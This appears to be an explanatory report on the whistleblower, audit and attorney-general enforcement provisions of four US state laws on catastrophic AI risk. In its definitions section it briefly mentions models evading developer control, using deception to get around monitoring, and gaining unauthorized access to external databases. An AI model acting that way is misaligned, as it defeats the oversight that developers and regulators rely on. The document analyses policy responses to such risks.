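# Whistleblower protection, third-party audits and attorney-general enforcement in AI safety laws

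## The laws and the three checks they rely on

Four American states have laws on catastrophic risks from the most powerful AI models. The legislatures of California and New York passed theirs in 2025, and those of Connecticut and Illinois followed in 2026. The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. They require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. No state agency approves the rules in advance, and none of the statutes sets a level of danger at which a developer must withhold a model. The legislatures relied instead on three checks. Employees who report problems have some protection against dismissal. Outside auditors, so far only in Illinois, will examine whether a developer followed its rules. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can sue for a penalty.

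The laws are arranged this way because developers hold the evidence. A developer knows which tests it ran on a model, how the model did, which safeguards failed and what its staff do with unreleased models. Outsiders know only what it publishes. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), an open letter from current and former AI company staff, complained that companies had only weak obligations to share such information with governments and none to share it with the public. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, points out that the companies also hold much of the technical expertise. Legislatures therefore lack the knowledge to write detailed safety rules well. If a legislature lets developers write the rules instead, it has no obvious way to learn whether they follow them.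 The three checks address this second problem.

### What the laws cover

The definitions come from California's SB 53, and New York and Illinois copied them almost word for word. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes the full text of SB 53 in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model and report serious incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three states cover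 only large frontier developers, so smaller ones face no penalty under those clauses for breaching these duties.

Only a large frontier developer must have a *frontier AI framework*, the document that holds its safety rules. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that apply above them, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. California and Illinois require the developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which is a little more demanding. In all three states, the developer picks its own thresholds. It must describe its approach to using outside testers, but it doesn't have to use them to any minimum extent. It must review the framework every year and can make a material change at any time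 if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer can therefore drop a commitment it finds inconvenient, but it cannot lawfully ignore one that it still publishes.

*Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

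1. by giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
3. by evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price is not property damage. The definition also excludes harms that add up from many small incidents, however large the total.

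A *critical safety incident* is any of four events. The first is someone accessing, altering or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without authorization, resulting in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

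This list is narrow. The first item does not cover the theft of a model's weights if nobody is hurt. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. On a plain reading, such a break-in is reportable only if it causes injury or damage on the scale above, if loss of control leads to death or injury, or if the model also deceived its own developer. California's employee-protection chapter has a somewhat wider definition that includes smaller general-purpose models and thefts of weights that lead only to property loss. The wider definition affects who is protected, because the chapter protects *covered employees*, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of these incidents.

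### How the provisions came about

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox on the exit agreement that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. The agreement, quoted in Willison (2024), barred former employees for life from criticizing the company, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He conceded that earlier exit documents had contained a clause about cancelling equity, but said he had not known of it (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Vox then obtained documents with such clauses, and Gizmodo reported that some bore Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI was releasing most former employees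 from the ban on criticism.

The "Right to Warn" letter followed on June 4, 2024. Of its thirteen signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and six withheld their names. Their complaint about confidentiality agreements got most of its force from the OpenAI affair, but another of their arguments was more relevant to the form of the later laws. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who saw a company release a model without adequate testing therefore had no violation to report.

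SB 53 deals with this by making it unlawful for a company to breach its own framework, so an employee can report the breach as a violation. It also protects reports of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, whether or not anyone broke a rule. The signatories had also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. SB 53 does not include that protection. It covers only reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company.

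California's first attempt at a law failed that same year. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to submit safety plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety from models under their direct control. Developers would also have had to be able to shut those models down (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. Yet he agreed that there was a problem to solve, and accepted that California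 might have to act without Congress, provided it acted on evidence.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. SB 53, also by Wiener, was meant to put the report's recommendations into law. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee called the bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Newsom signed it exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

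SB 53 does not seem to answer Governor Newsom's objection about size, since it still selects models by computing power and adds a revenue test. The legislature did require the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, and it noted in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies might one day call for further legislation. The main change is that developers must disclose and follow their own rules, instead of facing the safeguards and liability that SB 1047 would have imposed.

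The expert report also supplied the slogan for this approach, "trust but verify". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain that policymakers who regulate early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait leave society exposed. The approach addresses this by letting companies design their own risk management, making them disclose the evidence behind it, and giving government bodies the means to verify their claims. SB 53 implements the verification part less fully. It contains no audit duty, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models.

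The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI, and reports that Newsom offered it as a blueprint for other states. New York had already passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) gives the original text, which prohibited a developer from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) recounts how lawmakers then replaced much of that text with California's. They removed the prohibition, which was the only rule in any of these laws that would have judged a developer's decision to release a model by a standard the developer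 had not set itself. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the changes also cut the penalties to a tenth of the original figures and postponed enforcement to January 2027.

Illinois started from the same template in SB 315 and added the yearly audit. Connecticut put only the whistleblower part into a broad online safety statute. *Governor Lamont Signs Legislation Establishing Youth Online Safety Protections* (Office of Governor Ned Lamont, 2026) presents that statute as joint work of the governor, the attorney general and a state senator.

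### The four laws side by side

The table follows the statutory texts of California's SB 53; the New York State Senate (2026) bill that rewrote the RAISE Act; the Illinois General Assembly's SB 315, officially the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*; and the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026).

| State and law | In force | Whistleblower provisions | Audit duty | Attorney-general enforcement | Maximum penalty |
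|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | January 1, 2027 | No | No | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | Yes | Yes, yearly | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
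| Connecticut, Public Act 26-15 | October 1, 2026; internal reporting channel by January 1, 2027 | Yes | No | Yes | $1,000 per violation |

Connecticut's figure is not directly comparable with the others because it is the penalty for breaking the whistleblower rules. The state does not require developers to have a framework. Its definition of catastrophic risk also omits the third pathway, a model that evades control, although the law covers employees who work on loss of control.

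Published summaries disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers, so the "No" for New York needs defending. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* lists safeguards against retaliation for workers who raise safety concerns, and Best Law Firms' *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* also describes them, including a duty to notify employees of their rights. But Morrison Foerster (2026) finds no comparable protections in the Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds none at all.

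None of the amended Act's ten sections, numbered 1420 to 1429, protects employees. They cover matters such as definitions, transparency, incident reporting, penalties and ownership disclosure. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 didn't protect employees either. The mistaken summaries may be based on an earlier draft, since the bill was amended in committee, but that is a guess. Section 1424 does not affect existing rights, so New York workers keep whatever protection general employment law gives them.

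Two other summaries could mislead readers. Illinois and California's SB 53 have the same anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly reports to directors, but Davis Wright Tremaine treats the Illinois channel as an advance on California. Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* (2026) contrasts Connecticut with California because California offers a private right of action, meaning a right to sue without the government. An employee who suffers retaliation has that right, but it does not extend to breaches of the framework or of the reporting duties, for which only the attorney general can seek the penalty.

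### How the checks depend on one another

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that specialists will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before release, then releases a model without the test. Before 2026, the likely consequence was bad publicity. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with its published framework, so skipping the test violates state law. If the developer also claims in the model's transparency report that the test took place, that false statement is a further violation, unless the developer made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

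Someone still has to discover that the test never happened. A covered employee who knows this has reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law and can tell the attorney general, and California forbids the developer to retaliate. In Illinois from 2028, an auditor can also ask for the test records and must report any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report and send that copy to the attorney general within 30 days. The attorney general then decides whether to sue.

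Each step depends on the one before it, and the framework is the most vulnerable step because the developer writes it. If the framework had promised only "appropriate testing", the employee would have had no clear violation to report, and the auditor might well have found the developer in compliance. An attorney general could argue that such a vague framework is not the "compliant document" that the statute requires, and New York's demand for detail would support that argument. No court has yet had to decide how specific a framework must be.

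New York's attorney general has the least information to work with. The Act provides for no auditor and does not itself protect employees, so the attorney general depends largely on what developers publish and on incident reports. Incident reports go first to an office within the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing them on but does not have to. Illinois requires independent audits, and a developer can comply by meeting an equivalent future federal standard only if that standard also requires them.

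The penalty also does not cover retaliation. In California and Illinois, the attorney general can seek it only for a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident, a breach of the framework or, in Illinois, a missing audit. An employee who loses a job over a report must therefore rely on other remedies, in California mainly their own lawsuit.

If the attorney general receives a well-founded report and does nothing, nobody else can recover the penalty. California's one modest safeguard is that, from January 1, 2027, its attorney general must send the legislature and the governor an anonymized, aggregated yearly summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. SB 53 does not require the summary to state what the office did about them.

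## Working out which disclosures are protected

Before telling anyone that a safety test never happened, an employee will want to know whether the law protects the disclosure. Protection depends on who makes the report, what it is about, who receives it and how good the grounds for it are. A report that fails on any one of these may not be protected, even if the danger is real.

In California, two statutes determine which disclosures are protected, and they apply side by side. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees in every industry, but only when they report a breach of law. SB 53 added a second statute, whose main provision is section 1107.1 (full text on FindLaw). That section protects only covered employees, but they can report a danger from a catastrophic risk as well as a breach of SB 53.

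Under the two statutes together, any employee may report a breach of law, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework, but only a covered employee is protected for reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no breach. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves the right of other employees to report breaches under the general law. Illinois copied this arrangement.

### Who makes the report

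To be protected, a whistleblower must normally be an employee, and the law of the state offering the protection must govern the job. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis from early 2026, notes that California's Labor Code covers only people whose employment contracts are governed by California law. For section 1107.1, the employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026 the Institute could identify only two from public information, OpenAI and xAI. Newer models have probably added to that list, and an employee may know better than any outsider how much computing power a training run used.

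It is unclear how many people count as covered employees. The definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* depends on whether an employee is responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, which in this chapter include thefts of model weights that cause only property loss. A broad reading would cover every information-security engineer, since they all help to prevent such thefts. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or only those members of it who work on catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide. The broad reading is harder to defend in Illinois, where a theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury.

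A developer's own notices may help show whether an employee is covered. California, Illinois and Connecticut all require developers to tell covered employees about their rights. A developer can either post a notice in the workplace or write to each covered employee every year and get an acknowledgement. Unlike a posted notice, which names no one, the letters require the developer to decide who is covered, and an employee who has signed for one can later cite it as evidence.

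Contractors fall outside both tiers in California. This is a serious gap because frontier developers often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The Institute notes that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee, but that argument is a weak basis for risking a career.

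New York protects contractors better. Workers there rely on the state's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law. The New York State Senate's *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* defines "employee" to include former employees and individual independent contractors who are not themselves employers. The definition therefore covers a freelance red-teamer but not a red-teaming firm.

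Someone who works for an outside evaluator is employed by the evaluator, not the developer. The summary of section 1102.5 in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) refers to information that discloses a violation of law, without limiting this to violations by the employer. An evaluator in California that fired an employee for reporting a client's violation would therefore probably violate section 1102.5. But the developer could then stop using the evaluator, and neither California statute prevents that.

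### What the report is about

Reporting a breach of law is safer, and SB 53 created many new breaches to report. An employee of a large frontier developer can report that the company broke its framework, changed the framework without publishing a justification, or made a misleading statement about its compliance. An employee of any frontier developer can report a missing transparency report or an incident that the company kept from the state. Most of these breaches can be reported even if nobody was harmed. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, so their employees have far fewer kinds of breach to report.

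In Illinois, the whistleblower section takes effect a year before the duty to have and follow a framework, so breaking a framework during 2027 will not in itself violate the Act. But the General Assembly did not delay the ban on false statements about compliance with a framework, so under the Act's text an employee could still report a developer that claimed to follow its framework while breaking it.

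Connecticut's new law bars frontier developers from having rules that let them punish any employee for activity protected by the state's general whistleblower statute, which covers reports of suspected legal violations to public bodies. The state doesn't require developers to have a framework, so a developer that breaks its own framework hasn't violated the law unless it also broke another law, for example by deceiving its customers.

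Protection is harder to get for reporting a danger that breaks no law. In California and Illinois, the covered employee must have reason to think that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, and that the danger results from a catastrophic risk. Every limit in the definition of catastrophic risk therefore applies: the size of the harm, the single-incident requirement and the three pathways.

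The Institute for Law & AI works out what this excludes:

- A model might threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times. Those deaths might not come from a "single incident".
- A human might direct a model to carry out a cyberattack. The second pathway applies only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so the attack does not qualify however large it is.
- A danger that would kill 49 people is too small.

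Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects to the exclusion of lawful federal activity because such activity can still be deadly, and cites the atomic tests in Nevada. Connecticut's definition lacks the third pathway, so a covered employee there who expects a model to escape control is protected only if they also expect it to help with a weapon, or to commit a cyberattack or serious crime on its own.

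Deaths and serious injuries seem to count together toward the threshold of 50, so 40 deaths and 11 serious injuries would exceed it. The definition also refers to a foreseeable and material *risk* of harm on that scale, so a researcher who expects about 40 deaths but sees a real chance of 80 could still be describing a catastrophic risk. It would therefore help for a report to give the plausible upper range as well as the central estimate. No court has said how large a chance is "material".

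New York's general law has no such threshold. It covers disclosures based on a reasonable belief that there is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which the Institute reads as including significant harm to even one person.

Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a future catastrophe, and any employee may report a breach that has hurt nobody. Most of the listed critical safety incidents do require actual harm, but that list determines which employees are covered, according to the risks they work on. It doesn't limit what they may report. A December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press seems to misread the statute on this point. It reported that employees are protected only if the problem has already led to injury or death, or if they predict a catastrophe, and its comparison of SB 53 with other laws describes reports made before harm occurs as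 "not protected".

### Who receives the report

Section 1107.1 protects a covered employee who takes a problem to federal authorities or the attorney general. Inside the company, it protects disclosures to the employee's superiors and to any covered colleague who has the power to investigate, discover or correct the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency to these recipients. California's general whistleblower law is broader because it lets an employee report a breach of law to any government or law-enforcement agency.

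This difference could leave a careful employee unprotected. An employee might report a danger to California's Office of Emergency Services because it receives incident reports. The general law protects employees who report a breach there, but a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk that involves no breach is not protected, because section 1107.1 does not list the office. It is also unclear whether a covered employee is protected when reporting such a risk to a company lawyer who neither supervises them nor works on these risks, although large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel.

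The legislature did not define "federal authority", and both the Institute and Luskin doubt that the term clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or that of the United States, but this matters little because the U.S. Attorney General would be a federal authority anyway. The Institute raises the more serious problem that no federal body has established jurisdiction over these risks, and California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. As a result, an employee might make a fully protected report to an official who can do nothing about it.

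None of the AI statutes protects an employee who goes public, and the Institute notes that California makes no explicit exception even for imminent danger. New York's section 740 likewise covers disclosures to a supervisor or a public body. A worker there must normally make a good-faith effort to alert a supervisor before going to a public body, unless the danger is imminent and serious.

Connecticut's oddly drafted clause on catastrophic risk names no recipient for disclosures. The people whom California lists as internal recipients appear in the Connecticut General Assembly's text as people who might retaliate. The clause bars rules, policies and contracts that would permit retaliation, but does not expressly bar retaliation itself. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also describes it as a ban on making, adopting or enforcing such rules. If a developer retaliated by dismissing a covered employee,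 a court might treat the dismissal as enforcement of an unwritten policy, but the state would have to persuade the court to do so.

### How sure the reporter must be

California, Illinois and Connecticut all require "reasonable cause to believe" for protection against retaliation. The employee must hold the belief and have grounds that would lead a reasonable person in the same position to share it. The belief can turn out to be wrong. An engineer who finds no record of a promised biological-weapons test and reports a breach may have had reasonable cause, even if it later emerges that an outside firm ran the test and kept the records.

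For the anonymous internal channel, the same three states require only "good faith", meaning that the employee honestly holds the belief. The Institute points out that this difference can leave employees unprotected. A covered employee with an honest but poorly supported worry can use the internal channel exactly as the law intends. But if the company then works out who sent the report and punishes the sender, the employee has no claim under section 1107.1, because protection requires more than good faith. An employee with only a hunch should try to collect some evidence before using even the anonymous channel.

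Critics disagree about how demanding the standard is. Luskin argues that SB 53 departs from ordinary whistleblower law by requiring more than a good-faith concern. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local transparency group, told the San Francisco Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The statute requires "reasonable cause" rather than proof. The Institute considers that wording favorable to whistleblowers, and California's general law uses the same phrase. Rosenberg is right about the practical difficulty, because the employee must have reasonable cause to believe the risk is catastrophic, and few people can say confidently whether a new kind of failure would injure 30 people or 300. The Institute expects that uncertainty to discourage some people from reporting.

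Business groups, on the other side of the debate, also criticized this wording. In a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called the terms inherently subjective. They wanted a bright-line rule and pointed out that researchers working on something new often disagree about what counts as a risk.

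### Four people with two reports

Suppose four people have worked on the same new model: a safety researcher and a product engineer employed by the developer, a freelance red-teamer, and an employee of an outside evaluation firm. Each considers making two reports to the state attorney general. Report (a) is that the developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework. Report (b) is that the model poses a danger that would kill about 40 people and injure few others. The danger in (b) breaks no law, and there is no material risk of a larger toll.

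The table assumes a large frontier developer, reasonable grounds for each belief, and a date after January 1, 2028, when all the duties apply. It also assumes that the New York workers have already told a supervisor.

| Reporter | Report | California | Illinois | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | (a) broken framework | Yes, as a covered employee and under the general law | Yes, as a covered employee | Yes, under the general law | Probably not: no framework duty |
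| Safety researcher | (b) 40 deaths | No: below the threshold | Not under SB 315; probably under the general law | Yes: no minimum toll | Not under the new law: below the threshold |
| Product engineer | (a) broken framework | Yes, under the general law | Yes, under the general law | Yes, under the general law | Probably not: no framework duty |
| Product engineer | (b) 40 deaths | No: not a covered employee, and below the threshold | Not under SB 315; probably under the general law | Yes: no minimum toll | Not under the new law |
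| Freelance red-teamer | (a) broken framework | No: not an employee | Not under SB 315; under the general law only if really an employee | Yes: individual contractors count | No |
| Freelance red-teamer | (b) 40 deaths | No | Same as for (a) | Yes | No |
| Evaluator's employee | (a) broken framework | Not against the developer; probably against the evaluator | Not against the developer | Probably not: the developer is not the employer | No |
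| Evaluator's employee | (b) 40 deaths | No | Not against the developer | Probably not | No |

The Illinois entries depend on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves in place. Since January 2025, that Act has also covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, which fills much of the gap left by the threshold of 50. California's section 1102.5 has no equivalent provision. CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, maintains in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that existing state law already protected employees who raise public safety concerns. If that is right, the two employees in Connecticut may have some protection for (b) outside the new law.

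Raising the estimate from 40 deaths to 60 changes only one of the California answers. The safety researcher is then protected if the danger follows one of the listed pathways, but the other three people are no better protected than before. At 40 deaths, the best course for either of the developer's employees in California is to look for a related breach, such as a safeguard the developer promised in its framework but didn't apply. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is less useful here, because a risk of 40 deaths doesn't meet that definition either.

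### How the protected group became so small

Under early drafts of SB 53, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could qualify for protection, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 1047 had been similarly broad, and Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended covering contractors and third parties. Amendments made between September 2 and 5, 2025, about a week before the legislature finished with SB 53, limited protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. The committee analysis of September 11 lists the removal of contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns, and states that red-teamers and auditors lost protection as a result.

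It is unclear who asked for the narrower definition. Senator Wiener told the newspaper he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. The Senate Rules Committee released letters from interested groups but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, gave the fullest explanation. He said companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that wider access to the protections would have let many more people misuse them.

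*More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control written before the bill became law, makes that worry more specific. It argues that an employee facing dismissal could file a whistleblower claim on weak evidence and get a court order freezing the decision for months, which it calls a "layoff shield". The argument is mainly about remedies, but it helps explain why companies would want the protected group to be small.

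The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, backed an early draft but called the narrowing concerning. Luskin expects companies to contest every qualification in the definitions, which would make cases long and expensive. She concludes that the law is "all but unusable for whistleblowers" and prefers a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would cover contractors and set no minimum number of deaths.

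The Institute for Law & AI shares many of these objections but sees one advantage in a narrow group. The people responsible for critical safety incidents are probably best placed to judge the risks, so their reports should be better informed. Everyone else who works for the developer can still report breaches under the general law.

The second of these points is stronger. Many safety complaints that would once have concerned lawful conduct now concern a breach of the framework, which any employee can report. Critics who call the law unusable overlook this. The argument about who is better informed is harder to accept as a defense of the final text. It might justify leaving out sales staff, but the September amendments removed all contractors, and a contract red-teamer who has spent weeks trying to make a model produce weapon designs knows more about that danger than most of the developer's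 own employees.

The business groups went further and argued that section 6310 of the Labor Code and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act made the whole whistleblower chapter unnecessary. But section 6310 concerns unsafe working conditions, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report fraud and breaches of securities rules. Neither would help an employee who believes that a lawfully released model could kill members of the public. Luskin points to a more useful fallback in California's common law, which lets employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy. She thinks it gives AI employees significant rights without SB 53's thresholds. But an employee who relied on it would have to persuade a court that firing someone for reporting a lawful danger violates an established public policy, and could not be sure before making the report that the court would agree.

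## Making a report and proving retaliation

An employee with a protected concern can report it to the developer or directly to a public authority. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California leaves this choice to the employee, who does not lose protection by skipping the internal channel. The law specifies in some detail how the developer must respond to a report, but almost nothing about how the authorities must respond.

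### The internal channel

Section 1107.1 requires every large frontier developer to have a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. According to the text on FindLaw, the developer must update the person who made a report each month on the status of the investigation and the company's response. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share it with that person, but the section does not forbid doing so. A developer that wants its staff to trust the process should add that prohibition itself.

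To send monthly updates to an anonymous reporter, a developer needs a two-way channel, such as a web inbox that the reporter opens with a case number. The statute leaves most other design choices to the developer. It sets no deadline for finishing an investigation and no minimum content for the updates, so a developer might comply by writing "still under review" every month. It also does not define "reasonable". The Institute warns that a company could put the channel under its in-house lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or under an executive who might be the subject of a report.

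A company's own whistleblowing policy can fill these gaps, but SB 53 does not require developers to publish one. Before using the company's internal reporting channel, an employee should find out who reads the reports, whether staff outside the safety team can use the channel, and whether the company has promised not to try to identify the sender.

The notices employees receive may not answer those questions, since they only have to cover rights and responsibilities under the section. A developer must either post notices or write to staff each year, though Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's summary for employers, could give the impression that it must do both. A developer that posts notices must also give equivalent notice to new covered employees and, periodically, to those who work remotely.

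The content of an anonymous report can still reveal who wrote it. If only four people had access to a set of test results and someone reports that the results do not exist, the company can narrow the source to those four. The Institute thinks developers will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if they let only covered employees use the channel, and SB 53 does not expressly bar them from trying. A developer could reduce the problem by opening the channel to everyone. California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a breach of law to a colleague with authority to investigate it, and the Institute reads this as covering reports made through the channel.

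Anonymity can also make a later lawsuit harder. An employee who claims retaliation must connect the dismissal to the report, and a manager who had no idea who sent it cannot have dismissed the sender for it. If managers guessed, the employee has to prove it. A dated private note of remarks or questions that suggest the company knows can help an anonymous reporter do so.

### Reporting to a public authority

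Covered employees in California can call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline, which refers calls to the responsible authority for review and possible investigation. If a danger breaks no law, there may be no responsible authority. Employees who report a violation of the law can also go directly to another state agency.

The Institute expects the incident-reporting rules to affect how much companies tell their staff. An employee who knows about an imminently dangerous incident but has heard nothing about the required 24-hour alert may have reasonable cause to believe that the company missed the deadline, and can then report it to the attorney general. A company can avoid such reports by telling the staff involved that it has alerted the authorities.

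The outside channels offer less confidentiality. According to the Institute, neither the attorney general nor the Office of Emergency Services has to guarantee a whistleblower's anonymity. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from outsiders such as journalists and competitors. But an investigator who questions the developer may still reveal the source, deliberately or not.

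Illinois offers the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline for the same purpose. Its legislature also tried to exempt employees' reports from public-records requests but seems to have made a drafting mistake. The Illinois General Assembly's text exempts "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but Section 30 covers how the Act fits with other laws, and the whistleblower provisions are in section 20. A court would probably correct the reference, since "covered employee report" can hardly mean anything else. Until the legislature fixes it, though, someone who requests a copy of a report could argue that the exemption covers nothing. Before sending anything in writing, an employee in Illinois would do well to ask the attorney general's office how it will protect their identity.

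### The two-step test in California

A developer that dismisses an employee a few weeks after they make a report will almost certainly give a reason other than the report, such as poor performance, a reorganization or a breach of confidentiality. Most retaliation cases depend on how the court assesses that reason.

Section 1107.1 divides the work of proof into two steps:

1. The employee must show by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the protected report was a *contributing factor* in the dismissal.
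2. The developer must then show by *clear and convincing evidence*, a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report.

Because the two standards differ, the developer loses if the evidence makes it only slightly more likely than not that the employee would have lost the job anyway.

The legislature took this test almost word for word from section 1102.6 of the Labor Code, which applies to claims under the general whistleblower law. The burden of proof is therefore nearly the same whether an employee sues under the general law or the new one. California's Supreme Court settled the meaning of section 1102.6 three years before SB 53, in Justice Kruger's opinion in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022).

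Wallen Lawson looked after a paint manufacturer's products in Lowe's home improvement stores. He claimed that his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong color, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a deep discount and the manufacturer would not have to buy it back. Lawson made two anonymous complaints to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor directly that he would not take part. The company investigated and eventually told the supervisor to stop, but it let the supervisor continue to manage and evaluate Lawson. Lawson had been missing his sales targets and was on a performance improvement plan. Some months later the company fired him for failing to meet the plan's goals.

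A federal trial court ruled for the company without a trial, using a three-step test from *McDonnell Douglas v. Green*, a 1973 U.S. Supreme Court decision on employment discrimination. The employee first presents a basic case, and the employer then states a legitimate reason for the dismissal. Finally, the employee must prove that the stated reason was a pretext, or cover story. Lawson could not prove this because his sales record really was poor.

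The federal appeals court asked California's Supreme Court which test applied, and Kruger's opinion, which all the participating justices joined, rejected the three-step test for these claims. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, a court assumes that the employer had one true reason and tries to find it, but section 1102.6 allows for several reasons. An employee who performed badly can still win if the report was one of the reasons for the dismissal and the employer can't meet the higher standard at the second step. The court did not decide whether the company had retaliated against Lawson.

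The company had objected that this would send too many weak claims to trial. Kruger answered that an employer can still ask for judgment before trial if it has strong enough evidence on the second step, and that complaints about the standard itself belong with the legislature. A developer with a good written record from before the report can therefore still defend itself, and the test mainly hurts one that starts collecting reasons afterwards. Kruger also notes that the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act uses a nearly identical test, so the Act's record in finance gives some idea of how often employees win under such a test.

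### What a California court can order

A dismissed researcher may need a fast remedy more than money, and section 1107.1 is unusually favorable to employees who seek temporary orders. A covered employee can ask the superior court for an injunction while the case is pending, for example to keep the job. The employee need only show "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding whether an order is just and proper, the court must also consider whether the dismissal would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the injunction.

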